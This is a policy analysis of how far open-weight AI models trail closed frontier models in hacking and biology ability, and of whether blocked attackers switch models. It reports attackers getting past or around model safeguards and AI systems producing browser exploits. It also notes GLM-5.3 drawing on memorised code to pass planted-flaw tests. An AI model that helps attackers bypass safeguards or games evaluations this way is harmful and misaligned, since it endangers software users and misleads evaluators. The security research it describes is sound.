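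For any single task, *a* is often close to either 0 or 1. If a model can build a working exploit for a particular flaw, that exploit does the same damage whether or not a more capable model exists. The important quantity is therefore the number of harmful tasks that only the closed model can do. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers can now run long hacking jobs unobserved on an open-weight model near the frontier. It makes little difference to these attackers that Anthropic has a better model and restricts access to it.

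Months are also an awkward unit because the same lag can mean a larger or smaller gap in ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a model four months behind performs about 70% as well as the frontier. If performance doubled every four months, that model would perform half as well as the frontier.

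### How to measure a lag in months

The simplest way to measure the gap is to count how many months earlier a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this in June using Artificial Analysis's general index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, so the 3.4-month gap doesn't show how long an open-weight model would take to catch up with Fable.

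The best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It measured the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model then available and finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

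For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scores 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November 2025. By those scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open-weight model came out, so a figure taken on release day, like yaroslavvb's, will usually be smaller than an average over time.

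Epoch AI's four-month estimate is also lenient in how it handles uncertainty. The group recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate would raise the average lag to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to cover.

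Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may still be too low. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Second, closed laboratories don't always release their best models, and an unreleased model may have too few public results to be included in the index. This matters here because the dispute is about restricting the models that companies hold back for safety.

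### Why different tests give different lags

Testers measured GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, in at least five ways.

| Test | Closed models it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's general index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
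| CAISI's tests of all abilities | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |

The AISI results come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. The short tasks are 70 exercises in skills such as reverse engineering, and each model got five attempts per exercise. The longer test is a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, and AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

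The same institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability had narrowed. The gap in general ability had, if anything, widened slightly, since Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less on hacking than on CAISI's tests as a whole. The pattern is similar for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI put eight months behind the American frontier overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*) and AISI put about five months behind on short hacking tasks. One plausible reason is that Chinese developers compete hardest on programming, which requires many of the same skills as hacking.

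A model's performance also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and keeps it working through a long job. Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open-weight models trailed Claude Opus on harder programs, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. AISI didn't tune its set-up to each open-weight model and says its results probably underestimate these models slightly. Attackers can share a good harness once somebody has built it.

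A study described by 4o4-ai, in a repost from the newsletter Import AI, graded hacking tasks by how long human professionals need for them and found GLM-5 5.7 months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models trail by about seven months. It also lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. That longer lag matters for an attacker who can't rent servers and doesn't trust a hosting company.

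Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of the lag in biology. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities, and there are reasons to expect a different lag in biology. A hacking test can check automatically whether an exploit works, but a biology test mostly checks written answers, which may be weak evidence of whether someone could do the work in a laboratory. So even if open models soon match frontier models on written questions, the real danger could change much less than the scores.

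### Kimi K3: close on general tests, far behind on exploits

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, it trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's tests. Measured simply by release dates, K3 was about five weeks behind Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a lag of six to eight months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published, and beat Fable 5 on 12.

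A week later UK AISI and CAISI published hacking results that gave a very different impression.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best closed models | K3 as a fraction of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits giving full control, from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 | 20 on average | 0 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, from 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 | About 0.15 |
| Average steps reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 0.6 |

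The last column gives three rough candidates for *a*. With the diversion and monitoring figures used above, restricting the best closed models would have cut harm by 100%, 83% or 31%. Which one is right depends on what the attacker wants. An intruder who gets 17 steps into a company's network may already have stolen something valuable, so counting only complete attacks understates the danger. All three candidates are based on test scores, not measurements of harm, and the two institutes ran only a few tests on K3.

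Repeated attempts can make up for some of a model's unreliability. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Retries also cost less with open-weight models. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones, a simulated network, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, a clumsy first attempt may alert defenders, who could then block further attempts.

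Moonshot has since released K3's weights, TechInformed reports.

### Has GLM-5.3 caught up with Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. In June, it forecast that other companies would catch up in 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its weights two weeks later. If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, the head start lasted a little under five months, and the first downloadable rival arrived less than three months after Anthropic's forecast.

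Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, holds that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures". Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) come close to agreeing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in making an open-weight rival look dangerous, but Lambert reached a similar conclusion even though he has been defending open models.

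The measurements are less favourable to GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that it was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, but that closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Mythos was also unusually hard to match. In June, Epoch AI calculated that it was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, based on about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test exploit building.

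The security company Irregular reached a similar result with 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best performance Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In a separate test, the researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source programs. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on its memory of the original code, which helps a model spot a planted flaw but not one that was always there. This is a reason to distrust some scores, but closed models do the same thing, so it may not distort the lag much.

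The most practical test was an attack on the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before it ships them to users, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information public at the time. It compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. The result was a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox.

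In the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 also had to use an unpublished flaw to get around the browser's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The researchers meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but they spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic test environment.

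In a comparable earlier test, reported in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox patches. Its success rate was lower than GLM-5.3's six out of six, but the tasks differed. Mythos had to turn individual patches into exploits that ran the attacker's code, while GLM-5.3 could pick whichever fix in a release looked most promising and only had to read a file.

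GLM-5.3 can evidently do the kind of work that made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview. It is still behind on Epoch AI's index, so "by all measures" is an overstatement. But by October, *a* was probably close to 1 for an attacker who wants to steal files from Firefox users, though it may have been much lower for one who needs to break into Chrome.

### Would an open Mythos have been bearable?

A few weeks earlier, Lambert had made the bolder claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He expected that there would have been more break-ins and some real damage, but that existing trends would have sped up rather than the risk changing suddenly. His evidence was that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and little seemed to have happened. He treated the warnings about open-weight models as a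 prediction that events could prove wrong.

There was then a rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, including some in GitLab, a widely used software development platform. People in the industry called it "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were overstretched. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software.

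Lambert quoted statements from April in reply to readers who had objected that nobody serious ever predicted a catastrophe. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster", and Anthropic warned that the consequences of such abilities spreading could be severe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos". Lambert finds that prediction more reasonable, but says the chaos has so far been confined to companies that run large digital products.

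His inference from September to April has a serious weakness. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for almost five months and, according to Fasano and colleagues, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If Mythos's weights had been released in April, the software would still have had those flaws. A quiet September could mean that the danger was always small, or that the defenders' head start worked. GLM-5.3 is also probably the weaker model, and a month is a short time to judge by, since victims often discover a break-in long after it happens.

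The events of October don't prove Lambert wrong either. Disclosures can jump simply because defenders with better tools are finding more flaws, and he doesn't connect GLM-5.3 to any of the incidents. He also points out that the Firefox exploit is only one stage of an attack, because the attacker still has to get victims to open the page. If stages like getting victims to open a page usually hold attackers back, a weaker model does nearly as much harm as a stronger one. Then *a* would be high even across a wide capability gap, and restricting Mythos would have prevented less harm than Anthropic hoped.

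### What could widen or close the gap

Open-weight developers can catch up quickly on a particular skill without training a new base model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage of training that adapts a model to particular kinds of work. Z.ai announced the two models about two months apart.

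Copying from closed models may also shorten the lag. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at exploits than at most other tasks. The closed models' filters could have caused this weakness in the open substitute if they blocked exploit code, leaving little of it to copy.

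But Chinese models aren't always weak at hacking. Researchers at dualuse tested models on ten break-in scenarios built from vulnerabilities they had found themselves, including a way to take over accounts at a large American bank. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months older. The vulnerabilities weren't public, so Z.ai can't have tuned the model to them. Ten scenarios are a small sample, though.

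A shortage of chips, however, holds Chinese developers back. American export controls limit which processors they can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5's training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model) was about a tenth of GPT-5's, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 still came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Chinese developers have evidently found ways to get by with less compute, whether through more efficient training or distillation. That may become harder if closed laboratories keep increasing their compute faster than Chinese developers do.

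Chinese developers could also widen the gap by withholding the weights of their best models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Z.ai's two-week delay was a much milder step, and the company presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. If the Chinese government ordered longer delays or stopped such releases, the best open-weight models would fall further behind, but everyone who had already downloaded GLM-5.3 would still have it.

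## Which malicious users can switch, and which do?

Anyone with enough disk space can download GLM-5.3, but a teenager, a fraud ring and an intelligence agency would differ greatly in what they could do with it. Whether a blocked user can switch to an open-weight model depends on how hard the task is, what computers they can use and how much they already know.

| Who | What they want from a model | Is a current open-weight model good enough? | What running one takes |
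|---|---|---|---|
| Casual abusers | One picture or one page of text, right away | Usually | Nothing for a hosted chatbot; a gaming computer and some patience for an altered model that never refuses |
| Fraudsters and propagandists | Fluent text in large amounts | Yes | A gaming computer, or rented servers for a big operation |
| Criminal hackers | An agent that can work through a stranger's network for hours | Often for known flaws, less often for new ones | A hosting account or rented servers, and software to direct the agent |
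| States | All of the above, in secret | Yes for surveillance and propaganda, not always for advanced hacking | Their own servers and engineers, which many already have |
| Would-be makers of biological weapons | Expert advice on laboratory work | Nobody knows | The same as for hackers, plus a laboratory |

The table is a rough judgement of what these people *could* do. Most attackers whose choice of model is publicly known still use closed models, though rarely the newest ones.

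### Casual abusers and fraudsters

Someone who wants a threatening letter to an ex-partner can open DeepSeek's free chatbot in a browser. That takes no skill, but DeepSeek can keep a record of it. To run an altered model privately, they have to find it, install it and own a suitable computer. AI companies' threat reports mostly cover organised groups, so they contain almost nothing about how many casual abusers do this. The many sexualised images people made with Grok suggest that few do.

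Fraudsters have more patience, and their task is easy because a phishing email only has to look plausible. Open-weight models have been able to write one for years. Cisco Talos' *cybercriminal abuse of large language models* includes a phishing email written by an uncensored version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. A smaller model is good enough for a fake message from a bank, although Talos pointed out that larger models, which need more powerful machines, generally give better results.

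Longer frauds are more demanding. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep the conversation going. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or almost two every second. Such an operation hardly needs a frontier model, though at that size it might need rented servers.

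The studio was already using other companies' models. A small model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps look authentic, and another edited profile pictures. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, so the studio had no reason to replace it. If Claude had refused, the studio could have used another model for the conversations. Its victims might have noticed a drop in quality and stopped paying sooner, but nobody has tested this.

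Propagandists also use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work, citing a Chinese influence operator. A man in Bangladesh who used Claude to invent political news also had it write 1,500 descriptions of pictures. Claude couldn't generate images, so Anthropic thinks he probably took the descriptions to other companies' models.

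For propaganda, the quality of the writing may not matter much. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the propaganda Anthropic found drew little visible engagement and did little harm, and what reached a sizeable audience went out through established state broadcasters. Operations like these would probably do about as much harm with a weaker open-weight model, so *a*, the relative harm of a displaced attempt, is close to 1.

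### Criminal hackers

Most break-ins rely on weaknesses that defenders already know about or could have prevented. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) looked at attacks on flaws with a published proof of concept. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks it observed came within 48 hours of publication. A hacker trying to attack that soon needs a model that can quickly adapt published code and then navigate an unfamiliar network.

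Current open-weight models can do the first part well but are less reliable at the second. Even Kimi K3 usually got only partway through AISI's simulated network. A hacker would also normally need rented servers or an account with a hosting company to use the largest models.

In October, CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had left their AI systems exposed on the web, so its researchers could see what the groups were running. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED, reports that the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models. In almost all cases these were older versions.

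One group, working in Spanish and English, targeted Argentine health care and compromised at least 15 organisations using Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia, mainly with Claude Opus 4.8 but also with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat. The attacks ran from May to August, and Opus 4.8 was the best Claude model on general sale until 9 June, so it was an "older" model for only part of that time.

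The groups used several models partly to exploit differences in their safeguards. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told WIRED that protections vary even between models from the same company. So these hackers were already moving work to models with weaker safeguards, but they could do some of that by switching between Claude models.

The other two groups, one Russian-speaking and one Indonesian-speaking, had simpler software and less technical skill but still broke into numerous organisations (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker's token budget, rather than the difficulty of the engineering, is the main limit on such campaigns. This would give hackers who are short of money a good reason to switch even if Claude never refused them, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was far cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 in AISI's tests.

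Many hackers avoid paying for AI. For someone with a stolen account, using Claude costs less than renting a server to run DeepSeek. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some hackers appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen access, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

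It is harder to tell whether the hacker in Addis Ababa could switch. He was careless enough to leave his CV, with his full name, on the machine he was attacking from. Uren thinks Qwen 3.6 could now do the same job for him, but also writes that attackers can't simply ask open-weight models to run fully automated campaigns, and that expert users are the ones who benefit. Both claims can be true only if the hacker's partly automated attacks needed much less from the model than a full campaign would. He relied on Claude to fill in the gaps in his instructions, which is where a weaker model would be most likely to fail. He was also working from somebody else's hacked computer, which may not have had the graphics card that Qwen needs.

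Skill also matters a great deal in the other cases. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed logs that AI tools had left on hackers' computers. Novices got malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and couldn't improve them. Experienced hackers got much more out of the same kind of tools, including help finding unknown flaws. One French-speaking operator, a moderately skilled programmer, turned published research on a web vulnerability into a system for stealing passwords. The system had a list of 9,180 targets and collected data from 54.

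An expert who switches to an open-weight model can therefore make up for some of its weaknesses, while a novice mostly can't. Biasini's logs also include a novice programmer running a bulk email operation, who left nearly all the programming to the AI and then spent much of the time asking it to fix its own mistakes. A less capable model would presumably have made more mistakes and fixed fewer. So *a* is probably lower for novices than for experts, and restrictions on closed models should hold novices back more.

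Nobody has publicly identified the AI model used in one serious criminal case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports the first time Google caught criminals with a zero-day exploit (one for a previously unknown flaw) that it believes they developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular tool for managing computer systems, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google has high confidence that they used an AI model, and doesn't think it was Gemini. It could have been Claude, GPT or an open-weight model on the criminals' own server.

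### States

Many state operators evidently send secrets to American companies by using their models. Large states have strong reasons to avoid this, and they have the servers and engineers to run any open-weight model instead.

Anthropic found a Russian espionage group using Claude at every stage of operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits. It also saw Chinese state-linked groups using tools to open accounts in bulk and pool access to Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. This took a lot of effort, and the groups could have downloaded DeepSeek instead.

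Some of this work didn't need Claude. A local state security bureau in China used it to write daily briefings on overseas dissidents, and another Chinese operator used it to compile files on Catholic cardinals and Tibetan Buddhist groups. Any recent Chinese model can easily translate, summarise and format news. These users may have preferred Claude, or started using it before the domestic models were good enough. After Anthropic banned them, they could have switched to DeepSeek or Kimi and lost very little. For this kind of surveillance, *d* and *a* are both likely to be close to 1.

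Other operators used Claude to build a system and a local model to run it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and writes a dossier on any phone number the service enters. It runs on the service's own premises with local models, so banning the consultant didn't switch it off, as Anthropic acknowledges. A Chinese defence researcher built targeting software with Claude and connected it to a model on an internal network. The software's default scenario had 12 targets in Taiwan. A freelance team in Russia designed attack drones with a small language model on board.

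Anthropic doesn't name these local models, but they were almost certainly open-weight. They supplemented Claude instead of replacing it. Restricting Claude could have slowed development or made the software worse, but only before the software was finished.

A few state users who chose a Chinese service may have been using Claude without knowing it. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed customers the answers and kept at least some of those answers for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user, probably connected to the Chinese military, who was analysing camera footage of one person's movements. DeepSeek passed on requests from a technician handling data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry.

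These accusations come from a competitor. If they are right, DeepSeek forwarded requests to Claude that arrived through programming tools such as Claude Code. The hackers CrowdStrike observed were using Claude Code and DeepSeek during the same summer, so some of what it recorded as DeepSeek could in principle have been Claude, though neither company suggests this.

### Would-be makers of biological weapons

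Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill as well as written knowledge, so it makes sense to ask how much any model helps before asking whether a blocked terrorist could switch models.

The best evidence on novices is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. If a model doesn't help novices, neither restricting it nor switching to an open-weight substitute changes what they can do.

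This result has two limitations. A trial of 153 people can miss a modest benefit, and the models were from mid-2025. Much better ones have come out since. Anthropic says its tests showed that its 2025 models were far from being able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models.

CAISI's and SaferAI's newer tests of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 show that it will answer sensitive biology questions, but not that a beginner could carry out the work. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with an open-weight model from 2026. There is some reason to expect such models to improve at biology even if their developers don't aim for it. In Anthropic's own research, a model trained on a frontier model's answers could gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of those answers were about biology.

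The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were trained scientists, most with links to state institutions. Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines. Anthropic also withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Even so, these cases are the only public evidence of what researchers do when a company blocks this kind of request.

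In the first case, Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for research intended to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform's developers had already built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the operator returned within days and later sent biology questions to several more permissive models. Before releasing a new version, the developers checked that these questions did not reach Claude.

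For this platform's refused requests, the diversion share *d* was therefore close to 1. Individual scientists didn't have to do anything to switch, and the chikungunya project continued. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the other models were open-weight or how good their answers were, so the filter may still have made the research slower or worse. Claude also kept helping to edit the project's written results, so the scientists hadn't stopped using it entirely.

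A second researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, instead exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. A provider would hope for this outcome, because the researcher got a much weaker tool and Anthropic could still see the conversations and close the account.

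In the other three cases, the researchers mostly had no reason to switch because the filters allowed their work. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour, and two researchers redesigned venoms and toxins largely without interruption. Anthropic says its filters are meant to keep beginners away from known biological weapons, and that they can't distinguish an expert developing a new painkiller from one developing a new poison. It concludes that only vetted users should have access to such abilities. Anthropic already sells vetted access, so this conclusion suits it, but the toxin cases support it.

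A state laboratory that loses access to Claude can run the best open-weight model on its own servers. A lone terrorist could use the same model through a hosting company, which would leave records, or run a smaller model at home. Neither would get a laboratory or trained staff from the model. Restrictions on AI are therefore most likely to matter for people who have most of what they need but lack some expertise. None of the published evidence shows how many such people exist or what they would do after a refusal.

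### Why do attackers still use closed models?

Attackers' preference for closed models could mean that open-weight ones are poor substitutes, or that the closed models' safeguards were too weak to make anyone leave.

Some attackers have gone to great lengths to get better closed models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased version of Claude, all of which failed. This effort suggests that GLM or Kimi would not have served equally well. However, a thief might prefer Claude even to an equally capable open-weight model, because with a stolen account somebody else pays the bill and the activity appears under the victim's name.

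There is more evidence that the safeguards were weak. All four of CrowdStrike's groups got past them. Biasini found that most of the hackers in the Talos logs did too, without sophisticated techniques, and the Addis Ababa hacker met very little resistance from either model he used. People who are rarely stopped by refusals have little reason to look for a model that refuses less, so their continued use of Claude is almost no evidence of how good the alternatives are.

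It is more useful to look at what people did when a refusal did hold. The threat reports contain four fairly clear examples.

| Who | What stopped them | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker in the Talos logs | A model's refusal | An uncensored version, which completed the task |
| Z.ai staff trying to copy hacking skills | Claude Fable's cybersecurity filters | Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model |
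| The platform for life scientists | Claude's biology filter | A competitor's model, then several more permissive ones |
| The bird flu researcher | Filters on the stronger Claude models | Claude Sonnet 4, then Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Everyone in the table found another model, which supports the critics' claim that some users move. But only the first is likely to have switched to an open-weight model. Two went to closed models with weaker safeguards. One of these two users, Z.ai, makes some of the best open-weight models in the world, but it wanted to copy abilities that its own models lacked, so it had a special reason to stay with closed ones.

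Four cases can't give a value for *d*, because people who gave up would rarely appear in a threat report, and people who left for an open-weight model would be nearly as hard to find. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI see mainly what happens on their own services. If Claude refuses a hacker who then runs DeepSeek at home, Anthropic may see only a blocked request. For the same reason, the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's earlier study don't show how many attackers use other companies' models.

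The Talos logs have a similar bias. Axios reports that the hackers used mostly closed models, but Talos had collected the records that cloud-based tools such as Claude Code and Gemini leave on a computer, so someone using only a private model would probably not have been included. CrowdStrike and OALABS had better evidence because they examined the attackers' own systems and could see whatever was installed there. But together they cover four groups and one man, all careless enough to expose their files. More careful hackers may be more likely to run a model privately and less likely to get caught.

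Anthropic also reports that it found malicious hacking only with its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not with Fable or Mythos, and it credits the stronger models' safeguards. Z.ai's staff gave up on Fable because of its filters, which suggests that such safeguards do deter people. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable was on general sale for only about two of those nine months. Meyers points out that legitimate customers also use older models to save money, so Fable's higher price alone may have kept some attackers away.

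For now, if Fable refuses a hacker's request, the hacker can often use an older closed model and may not need an open-weight one. This will probably become harder as companies retire their older models. The bird flu researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 only after Anthropic had withdrawn Sonnet 4. Among the closed models in the November tests, the newest refused nearly every risky hacking request, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra completed many of them. Once models like those two are retired, attackers who now use an older Claude model will have a much stronger reason to try GLM or DeepSeek.

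## What do drug policy, crime prevention and online bans show about displacement?

Nobody knows how many attackers would move to GLM or DeepSeek if the older Claude models were no longer available. Researchers in other fields have measured how people respond to restrictions, and their results vary widely. When a drug company made its painkiller harder to abuse, other opioids seem to have replaced it almost completely. When police concentrated on the streets with the most crime in a city, crime often fell on neighbouring streets too.

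### Guns, drugs and black markets in the AI debate

People who argue about access to AI often bring up guns or drugs, but they rarely use the research on gun or drug policy. Supporters of open-weight models say that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. The line, adapted from an old American slogan against gun control, assumes that criminals will get AI models whatever the law says, while everyone else loses the models they would have used to defend themselves.

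Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, uses guns to argue the opposite. Handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, but grocery stores don't stock them next to the sweets, because a little friction keeps people from acting on an impulse. Miessler wants open models to be as good as closed ones and accepts that some models will help with murder or terrorism, but he doesn't want such help to be the norm for billions of people. He offers no evidence that friction works, and his argument fits impulsive acts much better than a break-in that takes weeks to plan.

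*The Inevitable Emergence of Black Market LLM Infrastructure* suggests that an illicit trade in models without safeguards could develop, like the existing trades in weapons, malware and personal data. But illegal gun dealers make money because guns are scarce, whereas anyone can already download a free model with its safeguards removed, so a dealer could charge only for convenience or secrecy.

Gomes quotes a 2024 paper on computing power: "squeezing one part of the supply chain puts pressure on other parts". This resembles what drug-policy experts call the balloon effect, according to the American Economic Association, in which a problem pushed down in one place reappears in another. Gomes's main comparison, however, is with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Gomes offers the agency as a rough model for supervising AI, so the comparison provides no evidence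 about what blocked users do.

The most systematic treatment is Sytsma (2026), *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, published by the research organisation RAND. It models each actor as weighing the value of an AI capability against the cost of getting it. A restriction that raises the cost deters only those for whom the capability was barely worth getting. As the technology gets cheaper, more people find it worth getting, so the same restriction becomes less effective. The model is theoretical, so real cases are needed to find out how many people a restriction stops.

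### OxyContin, generic pills and heroin

OxyContin is a painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pills and snorted or injected the powder to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pill with one that turned gummy when crushed. Misuse fell by about 40% over the next four years, but deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

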